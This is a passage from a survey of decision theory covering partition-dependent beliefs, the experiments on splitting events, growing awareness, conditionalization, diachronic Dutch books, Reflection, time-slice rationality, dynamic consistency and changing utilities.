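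### Which axioms allow the variation

Ahn and Ergin's axioms for a single list are the standard ones in Anscombe and Aumann's version of expected utility theory, in which the outcomes of acts are lotteries with known probabilities. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, satisfy Independence, and not treat all acts as equally good. Together with a further axiom, *State Independence*, this gives the agent a probability function for each list. State Independence also requires her to rank lotteries the same way whatever event occurs and however the list describes it. Her utility function is therefore the same for every list, and only her probabilities vary. (Safonov (2023), in *Framing of Ambiguity*, also keeps utility fixed while the framing of a problem changes an agent's beliefs.)

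So far, the probabilities for different lists could be unrelated. A version of the sure-thing principle connects them. It says that if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, her preference between them should not depend on those outcomes or on how the list divides up the possibilities outside the event. The ratio between two events' probabilities is then the same on every list that includes both. For example, fire is two thirds as likely as "neither" whenever both are on the list, even if a longer list also mentions floods.

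These axioms are enough for the weights if the lists can only become more detailed, as they would if the agent can't forget a possibility once someone has mentioned it. If she might face any list, the ratios must also be consistent with each other. Ahn and Ergin give an example with four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. When the list is "*a* or *b*; *c* or *d*", the agent thinks "*a* or *b*" is twice as likely as "*c* or *d*". On every other list, she treats all the events as equally likely. So on other lists, "*a* or *b*" is as likely as *c* alone, *c* is as likely as *b* alone, and *b* is as likely as "*c* or *d*". Together, these comparisons imply a ratio of 1 instead of 2, so no single set of weights fits.

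The axiom *Binary Bet Acyclicity* excludes such agents by ruling out cycles of preference among simple bets when the events behind each bet and the next can't both happen. Ahn and Ergin's (2009) *Supplement to "Framing Contingencies"* shows that, given their other assumptions, the axiom amounts to requiring that the relative weights of two events do not depend on the order in which someone splits up the list.

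*Partition Independence* removes all the variation by requiring the agent to rank two acts the same way under every list that can express both. The weights must then be additive, and the householder must give damage the same probability whether or not the insurer splits it.

A ban on all circles of preference, known simply as *Acyclicity*, has the same effect. To see why, let the householder choose between any two of the following, using the shortest list that can express both:

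- *Cash* pays $450 whatever happens.
- *Full cover* pays $1,000 for fire or theft.
- *Split cover* pays $1,000 for fire and $999 for theft.

When the list has only "fire or theft" and "neither", full cover is worth $400, so she prefers cash. Comparing full cover with split cover requires listing fire and theft separately, and she prefers full cover because it pays more for theft. But with fire and theft listed separately, split cover is worth about $499.83, so she prefers it to cash. Her preferences are therefore circular, even though they satisfy all the axioms for each list.

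Savage's theorem excludes this pattern because it uses a single ranking in which full cover is one act, however anyone describes it. Ahn and Ergin recognise the normative appeal of ignoring descriptions, but want to model how people behave. If the householder knows that "damage" here means only fire or theft, her two probabilities seem hard to justify. If she has overlooked theft, she does not yet have the information to correct the mistake.

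### Experiments on splitting events

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked car mechanics how likely various causes were when a car failed to start. The average probability the mechanics gave to causes other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine rose from 0.22 to 0.44 when the researchers split this category into more specific causes, such as the ignition system.

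In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found the same effect when they asked people about causes of death. On average, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent. But the estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which add up to 73.

Tversky and Koehler explained such results with *support theory*, the psychological theory behind Ahn and Ergin's model. Under this theory, the probability of one hypothesis against another is its support divided by the total support for both. In one study, they asked people to rate basketball teams from 1 to 100 and to estimate each team's chance of winning a home game against a particular opponent. If the home team is rated 60 and the visitors 40, the theory predicts an estimate of 0.6. The ratings accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the estimates, taking all the subjects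 together.

Changing a probability after reading a list of causes could be reasonable, since the list may remind people of causes they had forgotten or suggest that the causes mentioned are worth taking seriously. Neither explanation works for a 2003 experiment in which Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people how likely Sunday was to be the hottest day of the coming week. Everybody knows the days of the week, but the answers still depended on whether the wording led people to think of the other days as one group or separately.

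The results suggested that people compromise between their evidence and an equal division of probability among the events they have in mind. In Ahn and Ergin's version, the weight of an event is *αμ*(*E*) + (1 − *α*), where *μ* is an ordinary probability function and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose *α* is 1/2 and *μ* gives each day of the week a probability of 1/7. Sunday then has a weight of 4/7. If the list groups the other six days into one event, that event has a weight of 13/14, so Sunday's probability is 8/21, or about 0.38. If the list names all seven days, they have equal weights and Sunday's probability is 1/7.

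Knowledge of the subject seems to reduce the effect. Fox and Robert Clemen asked business students at Duke University to estimate how likely recent graduates were to have salaries in various ranges. How finely the researchers divided the ranges strongly affected the students' answers about Harvard law graduates, but it affected their answers about graduates of their own programme much less.

Splitting an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that mentioning unusual examples of an event can lower its judged probability, perhaps because people then think about those examples instead of more typical ones. Ahn and Ergin's model allows for this, because an event's weight can be greater than the sum of its parts' weights. They suggest testing the direction of the effect by checking whether people pay more or less for a bet when its description becomes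 more detailed.

Most of these experiments measured stated probabilities instead of choices. An exception is a study of hypothetical insurance by Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993). *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) reports that people in the study would pay more for a policy covering hospital treatment for any disease than for one covering it for any reason, although the second policy includes everything in the first. Different people evaluated the two policies, so nobody had to choose between them.

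Tversky and Koehler still thought it a mistake to give one event two probabilities. They called the principle that descriptions shouldn't matter "normatively unassailable but practically unachievable". They thought it unachievable because nobody can think of every relevant possibility. The experiments support the claim that people can't fully follow the principle, but they aren't evidence about whether people should.

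### When the list itself grows

Sometimes an agent changes its list of possibilities because it has thought of something new. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, gives the example of a planner deciding where to build a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner's list may be incomplete because it leaves out a tsunami, or too coarse because it includes a tsunami as a single possibility without distinguishing the directions it might come from.

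Ordinary learning reduces the number of states that an agent thinks possible, but discovering a new possibility increases it. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such discoveries, called *reverse Bayesianism*. The agent gives the new possibility some probability and lowers the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion. Suppose the planner gives a damaging storm a probability of 0.2 and no damage 0.8, then thinks of a tsunami and gives it 0.05. The planner must then lower the storm to 0.19 and no damage to 0.76, so that no damage is still four times as likely as a storm. If the planner later rules out a tsunami and conditionalizes, the old probabilities return.

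The rule leaves the tsunami's probability open and determines only what happens to the other probabilities, and even that is disputed. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones. For example, the planner might realise that a tsunami could have caused the damage that old records attribute to storms. Storms would then seem rarer relative to years without damage. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could divide this into two steps, first adding the tsunami and then reconsidering the records, but the planner may never hold the opinions that the first step alone would produce.

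Dietrich's theory covers new outcomes as well as new states, and lists that become finer as well as longer. He adapts Savage's six main postulates to an agent whose lists change, and proves that the agent satisfies them exactly when it maximises expected utility with each pair of lists and follows three rules:

1. The utilities of outcomes that remain on the list change only in their zero point and unit.
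2. The probabilities of events that remain on the list all change in the same proportion.
3. There are enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, whose probabilities never change however the agent describes them.

In our earlier example, the traveller's utility for Bangkok was three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The rule for utilities requires it to stay there if the traveller hears about Dublin. Someone who scores cities by their rank, with 1 for Amsterdam, 2 for Bangkok and 3 for Cardiff, can break this rule. If Dublin ranks between Bangkok and Cardiff, Cardiff's score rises to 4, so Bangkok is now a third of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff instead of halfway.

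The rule has no such force when two lists share only two outcomes, as each pair of lists in this table does.

| Cities on the list | Utilities |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff | 0, 0.75, 1 |
| Amsterdam, Bangkok, Dublin | 0, 0.75, 1.5 |
| Amsterdam, Cardiff, Dublin | 0, 0.5, 1.5 |

The first two rows imply that Cardiff's utility is two thirds of the way from Amsterdam's to Dublin's, but in the third row it is only one third of the way. No change of zero point and unit can make all three rows fit one utility function, yet the traveller has broken none of Dietrich's rules. He therefore concludes that utilities may need revising as well as probabilities. In the theories of Ahn and Ergin and of Karni and Vierø, only probabilities change.

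The rule for probabilities follows largely from a sure-thing principle that applies across lists. In Dietrich's example, if two acts have the same outcomes whenever it doesn't rain, the choice between them doesn't depend on whether the agent thinks of one kind of dry weather or seventeen. As in Ahn and Ergin's model, this keeps the ratios between the probabilities of events that stay on the list the same. But when the insurer splits "fire or theft" into fire and theft, the only event on both lists is "neither", so there is no ratio to preserve. The householder may therefore raise the probability of damage from 2/5 to 1/2 without breaking Dietrich's rules.

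Dietrich also considers a stronger rule, which requires an event to have the same probability under every description. The householder would break this rule. In his own example, two countries might go to war. An agent who considers separately whether each country will attack the other finds each attack unlikely. But when the same agent thinks only of "war", it seems likely, because the agent doesn't ask who would start it. Dietrich accepts the stronger rule as part of the classical picture of rationality, but doubts that it suits an agent with limited awareness. To follow it, the agent would have to evaluate "war" as if it had the two attacks in mind, although it has not thought of them.

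The rule about coin tosses replaces Savage's assumption that the agent already distinguishes infinitely many states. Dietrich's agent may have a short list of states, provided it can add random events when it needs them. Adding three throws of a die, for instance, divides each state into 216 smaller ones. These additions must not change the agent's other preferences, and a run of ten heads must have a probability of 1/1,024 on any list that includes it.

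### Deriving the states from choices

In all these theories, the theorist decides which descriptions refer to the same event. Blume and colleagues leave this to the agent. Their agent ranks instructions such as "if there is storm damage, do *a*, otherwise do *b*", which they treat as simple computer programs. If the ranking satisfies their axioms, one can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities such that the agent prefers the program with the higher expected utility. The main axiom is a *cancellation* condition. Roughly, if two collections contain the same programs, the agent can't prefer every program in one collection to its counterpart in the other. Blume and colleagues use a stronger version that also applies this idea to the parts of each program.

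One example compares a home insurance policy that covers "damage" with one that covers "storm damage, fire damage and other damage". Whether the two descriptions refer to the same event depends on what the agent takes for granted about the world. If the agent hasn't noticed that they are equivalent, there may be states in which one is true and the other is false. The agent can then give them different probabilities using a single, ordinary probability function. On this account, a householder who does so hasn't changed her probabilities, because the two descriptions referred to different events for her all along.

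Blume and colleagues apply the same idea to a study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982), who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group learned how many patients out of 100 would be alive at various times. With surgery, 90 would survive the operation, 68 would be alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. A second group received the same information as numbers of deaths. Only 18 per cent chose radiation in the first group, compared with 44 per cent in the second. The theory requires someone to make the same choice under both descriptions only if they take it for granted that "90 live" and "10 die" are equivalent.

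The freedom to choose the states makes the theory hard to refute. Blume and colleagues cite Konrad Grabiszewski's result that, in a finite problem, any complete and transitive ranking that also satisfies a monotonicity condition has an expected-utility representation for some choice of states. So unless the states are fixed, we learn little from the fact that someone maximises expected utility. As with redescribing outcomes, we need to know which distinctions the agent really makes. We could ask the householder whether there can be damage without fire or theft. If she says no, she can't defend her two probabilities by claiming that they belong to different events.

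## Whether credences and utilities must persist over time

Splitting "damage" into fire and theft gives the householder no new information. A walker who sees a barometer fall does learn something new, and nobody thinks her credence in rain has to stay the same. But Savage's postulates apply to one ranking at a time, and even the conditional preferences he defines are part of the agent's present ranking. On Monday, the walker could have a credence of 0.8 in rain given that the barometer falls, and know that her credence in rain will be 0.3 after she sees it fall, without violating any postulate.

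### Conditionalization

The usual way to connect the two days is conditionalization, which the philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, states before arguing against it. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is the agent's credence function before learning *E*, and *P*<sub>1</sub> is the one after learning *E* and nothing stronger, then for every *H*

$$P_1(H)=P_0(H\mid E)$$

The agent gives zero credence to every possibility in which *E* is false and scales up the remaining credences until they add up to 1. Suppose the walker has the following credences on Monday and then sees the barometer fall.

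| | Monday | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls, rain | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Barometer falls, dry | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Barometer steady, rain | 0.2 | 0 |
| Barometer steady, dry | 0.3 | 0 |

Her credence in rain rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but her credence in rain *given a fall* is 0.8 on both days. Conditionalization therefore requires her to change her credences without changing her view of what the evidence supports. If she always follows the rule, her credences on any later day depend only on her initial credences and what she has learned since, regardless of the order in which she learned it.

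### A Dutch book over time

Suppose the walker plans to ignore the barometer and keep her credence in rain at 0.6 whatever it reads. Her credences are in one sense perfectly stable, but a bookie who knows her plan can take money from her. This argument comes from David Lewis, and *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Paul Teller with first publishing it, in 1973.

On Monday the bookie sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and promises to refund the price if the barometer doesn't fall. By her credences this price is fair, because the ticket's expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 × $1 from the prize plus 0.5 × $0.80 from the refund, or 80 cents. The bookie also sells her a ticket for 10 cents that pays 20 cents if the barometer falls. This price is fair too, because her credence that the barometer will fall is 0.5. If it does fall, the bookie offers to buy back the rain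 ticket for 60 cents, and she agrees because her credence in rain is then 0.6.

| | Barometer falls | Barometer steady |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for 80 cents | sold back for 60: −20 cents | refunded: 0 |
| Ticket on the barometer, bought for 10 cents | wins 20: +10 cents | −10 cents |
| Total | −10 cents | −10 cents |

She loses 10 cents whatever happens. Hedden's version has larger stakes and adds a penny to each deal to give the agent a positive reason to accept. With those pennies added, the walker would lose 8 or 9 cents. If she instead planned to overreact, moving to 0.9, the bookie could buy the rain ticket from her for 80 cents, with the same promise of a refund, and sell it back for 90 cents if the barometer fell. If she also paid 5 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if the barometer falls, she would lose 5 cents either way.

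Her credences on Monday all obey the laws of probability. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a similar example with a sure loss of 2 cents and points out that the agent can't make all the bets at the same time, because one of them can be made only after the evidence comes in. This distinguishes his example from the Dutch book against the walker who had two credences in rain at once.

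The bookie also has to know in advance how she will respond to the evidence. If she has no rule and simply finds herself with a credence of 0.6 after the fall, nobody could have been sure on Monday of buying the ticket back cheaply. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* therefore restricts the argument to agents who update by a rule they have specified in advance. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) likewise takes Lewis's conclusion to be that an agent ought to *plan* to conditionalize. The walker's fault is that on Monday she has a credence of 0.8 in rain given a fall but plans to have a credence of 0.6 after one. The argument does not apply to a walker who plans to conditionalize and then does something else on Tuesday.

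An argument from accuracy has a similar limit. Suppose we again measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth. On Monday, the walker can calculate each plan's expected inaccuracy if the barometer falls. Moving to 0.8 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while staying at 0.6 has 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20. Conditionalizing is therefore the better plan according to her Monday credences. But if her credence on Tuesday is in fact 0.6, then 0.6 has the lowest expected inaccuracy according to that credence.

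### Two people in one shop

David Christensen objected in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) that a bookie can exploit two people in the same way. He imagines that his credence in rain is 25 per cent and his wife's is 50. A bookie gets him to risk $3 to win $1 if it stays dry, and gets her to risk $2 to win $2 if it rains. Each bet is fair by the credence of the person who accepts it. If it rains, he loses $3 and she wins $2, and if it stays dry, he wins $1 and she loses $2, so the couple loses $1 either way. Yet neither spouse seems irrational, and they have no general duty to agree about the weather. Christensen asks why a loss from one person's bets on Monday and Tuesday should be any better evidence of irrationality than a loss from a couple's bets.

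One answer is that Monday's walker and Tuesday's walker are the same person. Hedden thinks this assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. He compares the two days to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Suppose the bookie offers Tuesday's deal whatever she did on Monday, and adds a penny to each deal. Monday's walker then does better by her own credences if she accepts, whatever she expects to do on Tuesday, and so does Tuesday's walker, whatever she did on Monday. Yet both would rather that neither had accepted. Two people can end up in this position without either being irrational, so according to Hedden one person can do so over two days without being irrational.

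The comparison with prisoners is less convincing if the bookie only buys back tickets the walker already holds. A walker who foresees on Monday that she will sell for 60 cents can then refuse to buy for 80. A prisoner who can't influence the other has no comparable option. Hedden also admits that people usually care about their later selves more than prisoners care about each other, but he doesn't think this changes how we should judge the two cases.

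Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree with Christensen that people are not required in general to be coherent over time, but they think people are required to be in many particular cases. They think a Dutch book matters to a group of people, or to the stages of one person's life, when the people or stages share something they value and can coordinate their actions to get it. The spouses share their money but are not coordinating their bets while one of them weighs out beans. If they ran a betting business together, they would have good reason to settle on one set of odds. The walker's stages on the two days usually share both money and plans, so she usually has a reason to conditionalize. This reason can be weak when she can hardly coordinate with another stage of her life, and it may conflict with a reason to agree with other people.

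This account fits the cases well, but it changes what the argument establishes. The walker should conditionalize because it helps her get what she wants on both days, just as she might agree with a colleague to drive on the same side of a car park. If she can't share information between the days, Easwaran and Stern recommend only that she be as coherent as she can.

### Deferring to future credences

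If the walker expects to conditionalize, she can work out on Monday that her Tuesday credence in rain will be 0.8 if the barometer falls and 0.4 if it stays steady. She considers these outcomes equally likely, so the average is 0.6, which is her credence on Monday. Her Tuesday credence will be 0.8 only if the barometer falls, so her Monday credence in rain, conditional on having that Tuesday credence, is also 0.8.

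In 1984 Bas van Fraassen turned this relation into a requirement of rationality, *Reflection*:

$$P_0\big(H\mid P_1(H)=n\big)=n$$

An agent's credence in *H* should be *n*, supposing that its later credence in *H* will be *n*. Hedden gives an example in which this is sensible. An envelope on your desk contains your blood test results, and you know that reading them will make you optimistic about your health. You should be optimistic now, even though you haven't seen the results.

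He also gives two examples in which it is not. You may expect that after drinking tonight you will overestimate how safely you can drive, but that is no reason to believe now that you could drive safely then. While you eat cereal this morning, you can be sure that in ten years you will not remember what you had for breakfast, but this doesn't mean you should doubt that there is cereal in front of you.

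Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book like Lewis's, which also works against the sensible drinker. Suppose her credence that she will become 90 per cent sure of passing a driving test at midnight is 0.5, and her sober credence that she would pass, given that she does become so sure, is 0.3. This afternoon she sells a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if she would pass, but the sale is void unless she becomes 90 per cent sure. She also pays 30 cents for a second ticket, which pays 60 cents if she becomes that sure. Tonight, if she is 90 per cent sure, she pays 90 cents for a ticket like the one she sold. She has then lost 60 cents on the driving tickets and gained 30 on the second ticket, a net loss of 30 cents. If she never becomes that sure, she still loses 30 cents, the price of the second ticket.

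She could avoid the loss by raising her opinion of her drunken driving, but not betting when drunk is obviously the better remedy. Christensen concluded that if the Dutch book argument leads to a bad recommendation here, we should be suspicious of the same argument for conditionalization. R. A. Briggs answered in 2009 that the Dutch book against an agent who plans not to conditionalize reveals incoherence, while the one against an agent who violates Reflection reveals only that she doubts her future self. Anna Mahtani has disputed this distinction.

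Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, also rejects Reflection and calls its Dutch book argument fallacious. He argues instead that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational for an agent to choose to implement a change in its own credences that violates Reflection. The drinker who predicts her overconfidence has done nothing wrong so far, but it would be odd for her to swallow a pill whose only effect is to give her an opinion she now regards as mistaken. Maher treats conditionalization as a special case of this principle, which explains why it looks compelling as a plan, which the agent chooses, but less compelling as a prediction.

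Many philosophers accept a weaker version of Reflection, with exceptions for cases in which the agent expects to be irrational or to lose evidence. Hedden thinks this version is true but too narrow, because an agent should also trust a weather forecaster who has more evidence, and their own belief from ten years ago about what they were eating then. On his view, a credence is worth deferring to because of the evidence and judgement behind it, regardless of whether the agent will one day hold it.

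### Uncertain evidence and lost evidence

Conditionalization applies when the agent becomes certain of something. The walker may instead glimpse the barometer through a dirty window and become 70 per cent confident that it has fallen, without being able to put into words exactly what she saw. Jeffrey proposed a more permissive rule for such cases. If experience changes her credences in a set of possibilities *E<sub>i</sub>*, of which exactly one is true, then

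$$P_1(H)=\sum_i P_0(H\mid E_i)\,P_1(E_i)$$

Her new credence in rain is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.68. As with ordinary conditionalization, her credences in rain given a falling barometer and given a steady one stay the same. The rule takes the 0.7 as an input, so it does not determine whether a glimpse through a dirty window should have changed her credence in a falling barometer to 0.7, to 0.9 or not at all.

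Jeffrey's rule can permit too much. Suppose she wakes up with a credence of 0.3 in rain for no reason. If we let "rain" and "dry" be the possibilities whose credences changed, the change fits his formula. Hedden notes that we can describe any change of credence in this way by making the possibilities fine enough, so the rule forbids nothing unless we also have some idea of what can count as learning. The same difficulty arose with outcomes and states, which we can divide until every choice looks consistent.

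Losing evidence is harder for both rules to handle, because an agent learns nothing by forgetting. Hedden discusses Frank Arntzenius's example of a traveller who will reach Shangri-La by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. Travellers who come by sea have their memories replaced on arrival with false memories of the mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains. You can see them on the way, so you are certain of your route. Once you arrive, you know that you would remember mountains whichever way you had come, so your credence that you came by the mountains should apparently fall to 0.5.

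But you have learned nothing new about your route, so if you conditionalize, you stay certain. The same applies to ordinary forgetting. Someone who is certain of having eaten cereal today would have to remain certain in ten years, long after forgetting it. Hedden accepts that conditionalization can be read as covering only the gain of evidence, not its loss, but answers that we would then need another rule for Shangri-La.

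### Time-slice rationality

Hedden's own proposal is that rationality never makes direct demands across time. He calls a person at one moment a *time-slice* and defends two claims:

- *Synchronicity.* Your past and future attitudes have no direct bearing on what you ought to think now.
- *Impartiality.* When you work out what to think, you should treat information about your own past or future opinions just as you would treat information about somebody else's.

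The past can still matter indirectly, through what you remember. Hedden wants to replace conditionalization with a rule that specifies what you ought to believe given all the evidence you have now, regardless of how you got it or what evidence you have lost. Sarah Moss explores a related position in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*.

Two considerations support the view. First, Shangri-La seems to show that your evidence depends on your present state of mind. The second consideration comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she is identical to one copy, both or neither. If the Los Angeles copy then learns something about physics, we can work out what she ought to believe without settling that dispute. But conditionalization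 makes the original woman's credences relevant to what the copy should believe only if they are the same person.

One objection is that the view seems to permit wild changes of mind. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without any new evidence. If physicists at a conference each defend a different one of these interpretations, they may all be rational. This suggests that Frank is irrational because his opinions must be consistent over time, whereas the physicists need not agree with each other. Hedden replies that the physicists can rationally disagree only because their evidence differs. Frank has the same evidence all day, so at most one of his opinions can be rational given that evidence. The same would be true of the physicists if they shared all their evidence.

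This reply works only if a given body of evidence permits just one rational response, which Savage denied. On his view of probability, the walker may reasonably have a credence of 0.8 in rain given a falling barometer, while her neighbour reasonably has a credence of 0.3. If both are permissible, and the walker on Tuesday is no more bound by her Monday opinions than by her neighbour's, then she may adopt the neighbour's opinion on Tuesday without any reason. A theorist can resist that conclusion by keeping some requirement across time or by denying that the evidence permits both opinions. Someone who accepts Savage's view of probability and rejects every requirement across time has no objection to Frank.

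Other philosophers have argued that rationality also governs things that take time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* gives a test: a requirement is irreducibly *diachronic*, or across time, if someone can violate it without violating any requirement that applies at a single time. Abelard Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), argued that there are such requirements on mental processes like reasoning, which can't happen in an instant. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there might be rules for processes, as long as they derive from more basic rules for single times. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes at least one norm for reasoning over time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Someone who decides on Monday to visit Rome in June and never chooses a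 date may be doing badly, although she doesn't have to choose one on any particular day.

None of these replies shows that conditionalization holds without exception. In ordinary cases, where the walker remembers everything and her evidence supports only one credence in rain, both sides agree on what her credence should be. They disagree about why she should have that credence, and about what her credence should be when her memory fails or her evidence permits more than one.

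### Dynamic consistency

Economists usually connect the two days through plans instead of credences. Galanis (2021) defines *dynamic consistency* as the requirement that a plan be best by an agent's later preferences exactly when it is best by their earlier ones. He distinguishes it from *consequentialism*, which requires that an agent's preferences after receiving news not depend on past actions or on what would have happened if the news had been different.

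For an agent who maximises expected utility, the two requirements together lead to conditionalization. On Monday, let the walker compare a ticket that pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains with one that pays *x* dollars if the barometer falls. Both pay nothing if it stays steady. If her utility is linear in money, she prefers the ticket on rain when

$$P_0(E)\,P_0(H\mid E)>P_0(E)\,x$$

which is to say when *x* is less than 0.8. After the barometer falls, she prefers it when *x* is less than her new credence in rain. If that credence is 0.6 and *x* is 0.70, she prefers the ticket on rain on Monday and wants to exchange it for 70 cents on Tuesday. Only a new credence of exactly 0.8 rules out a reversal at every value of *x*.

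An axiom about plans can supply the connection between preference rankings that Savage's postulates lack. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, gives axioms from which both expected utility and Bayesian updating (conditionalization) follow. His axioms apply to the agent's preferences conditional on different events, so they can relate one ranking to another.

Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, reached a related result without assuming Savage's sure-thing principle, P2. They showed that an agent must update by Bayes' rule if it is dynamically consistent and its preferences satisfy Savage's other axioms both before and after it receives new information. The result is striking because many economists had dropped P2 to make room for agents whose beliefs no single probability function can represent. An agent that is willing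 to abandon plans, or whose later preferences break one of the axioms, can update in some other way.

Giving up P2 makes plans hard to keep. In this example, a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. The table, which follows Hill (2020), gives prizes in millions of dollars.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*<sub>1</sub> | 10 | 0 | 10 |
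| *g*<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| *f*<sub>2</sub> | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| *g*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Many people prefer *f*<sub>2</sub> to *g*<sub>2</sub>, because they know the chance of red but not of green. They also prefer *g*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>1</sub>, because they know the chance of "green or blue". Suppose they then learn that the ball is not blue. Both pairs now offer the same choice between $10 million on red and $10 million on green. If they ignore what they would have won on blue, they must choose the same way in both cases, and so reverse one of their original preferences. This is an instance of a general result that economists call a folk theorem. As Lapied and Toquebeuf state it, consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply P2.

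Hill argues that economists draw the wrong conclusion from such cases because they formalise dynamic consistency incorrectly. Under a better formulation, he argues, it no longer conflicts with other theories of choice. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* instead looks for updating rules that keep agents who dislike unknown probabilities dynamically consistent. For one family of such preferences, it shows that only one rule in a large class of reweighted versions of Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent.

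In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni argues that choices need not be consistent over time. This extends Hedden's view from beliefs to choices, on the grounds that a person at different times is no more a single decision-maker than several people are. If that is right, the walker who gives up the ticket on rain for 70 cents has merely disagreed with the earlier self who bought it.

There are also axiomatic theories of agents who do not conditionalize. *Non-Bayesian updating*, by Larry Epstein, Jawwad Noor and Alvaro Sandroni, models an agent who gives too much weight either to its earlier beliefs or to new data, and knows that it does. Such a walker might expect her credence to rise only from 0.6 to 0.7 when the barometer falls, although conditionalization would take it to 0.8, and she would allow for this bias in her plans. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*,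 gives axioms for people whose beliefs directly affect their well-being, such as patients who avoid a medical test because they dread the result. His theory identifies their preferences, beliefs and updating rules from their choices between menus whose contents depend on what happens. An agent can therefore satisfy a demanding set of axioms without conditionalizing, provided that the axioms allow it.

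The derivation of conditionalization from dynamic consistency also assumed that money is worth the same to the walker in rain and in dry weather, and on both days. Suppose that after the barometer falls, her credence in rain is only 0.6, but she has come to value a dollar in the rain 8/3 times as much as a dollar in dry weather. Then a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth as much to her as 80 cents for certain, because the ticket's expected utility is 0.6 × 8/3 = 1.6 and that of the 80 cents is 0.8 × (0.6 × 8/3 + 0.4) = 1.6. She makes all the same choices as someone who has conditionalized, so we can derive a rule for credences from the stability of plans only if we first assume that her utilities are stable.

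### When utilities change

Some apparent changes of taste leave utilities unchanged. Wanting coffee at breakfast and wine at dinner fits a single utility function if the outcomes include the time of day, and the diner who switched from salmon to steak had changed only a credence. An agent's utilities really change when the agent ranks the same fully described outcomes, or gambles on them, differently without having learned anything relevant.

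The economist Robert Strotz studied such changes in the mid-1950s, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He considered people who give special weight to whichever moment is present. Suppose that someone always counts later enjoyment at half its value. On Friday he has a bottle of wine that would bring him an enjoyment of 6 if he drank it at once, 10 on Saturday or 15 on Sunday. On Friday he values these at 6, 5 and 7.5, so he wants to wait until Sunday. On Saturday, however, drinking it is worth 10 and waiting is worth 7.5, so he drinks it.

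If he doesn't foresee this, he will pass up the 6 on Friday for the sake of a Sunday that never comes, and get what is, from Friday's point of view, the worst of the three. If he does foresee it, he has two sensible options. He can bind himself, for instance by leaving the bottle with a friend until Sunday, which on Friday would be worth up to 1.5 to him. Or he can follow what Strotz called *consistent planning* and choose the best plan that he will actually carry out. Since waiting on Friday leads to drinking on Saturday, he drinks the bottle on Friday. (A third possibility, which philosophers call resolute choice, is to stick to Friday's plan in spite of Saturday's preference.)

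Economists often treat consistent planning as a game between successive selves, each of whom expects the others to follow their own preferences. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) objects that this doesn't explain what it means for a single person to adopt such a strategy. It instead derives later preferences, under suitable assumptions, from the agent's present ranking of whole decision trees. The drinker's willingness on Friday to pay for a bottle he can't open on Saturday reveals what he expects to want on Saturday. A constructivist can therefore infer a predicted change of utility from a ranking the agent has at one time. But the agent's preferences still change, and the analysis doesn't show that the change is a mistake.

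Conditionalization, as a rule for credences, has no obvious counterpart for utilities. The argument from accuracy doesn't apply, because a liking for wine on Sunday can't be more or less accurate. Dynamic consistency would require the drinker to keep Friday's ranking of the three days. That may be good advice for him, since he would make the same complaint about impatience every Friday. It is much less attractive as general advice, because a child's plan to spend his adult wages on sweets gives his adult self no reason to buy them.

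Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about how to choose when one expects one's values to change. Pettigrew proposes using a weighted average of the utilities of one's past, present and future selves, rather than only one's present utilities or only those one will have when the outcome arrives. This treats the selves rather like members of a group making a joint decision. A musician who expects to become less adventurous, for example, would use this average to choose between touring, teaching and a job as a clerk.

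| | Touring | Teaching | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility now | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Utility in ten years | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Average, with equal weights | 7 | 8 | 0 |

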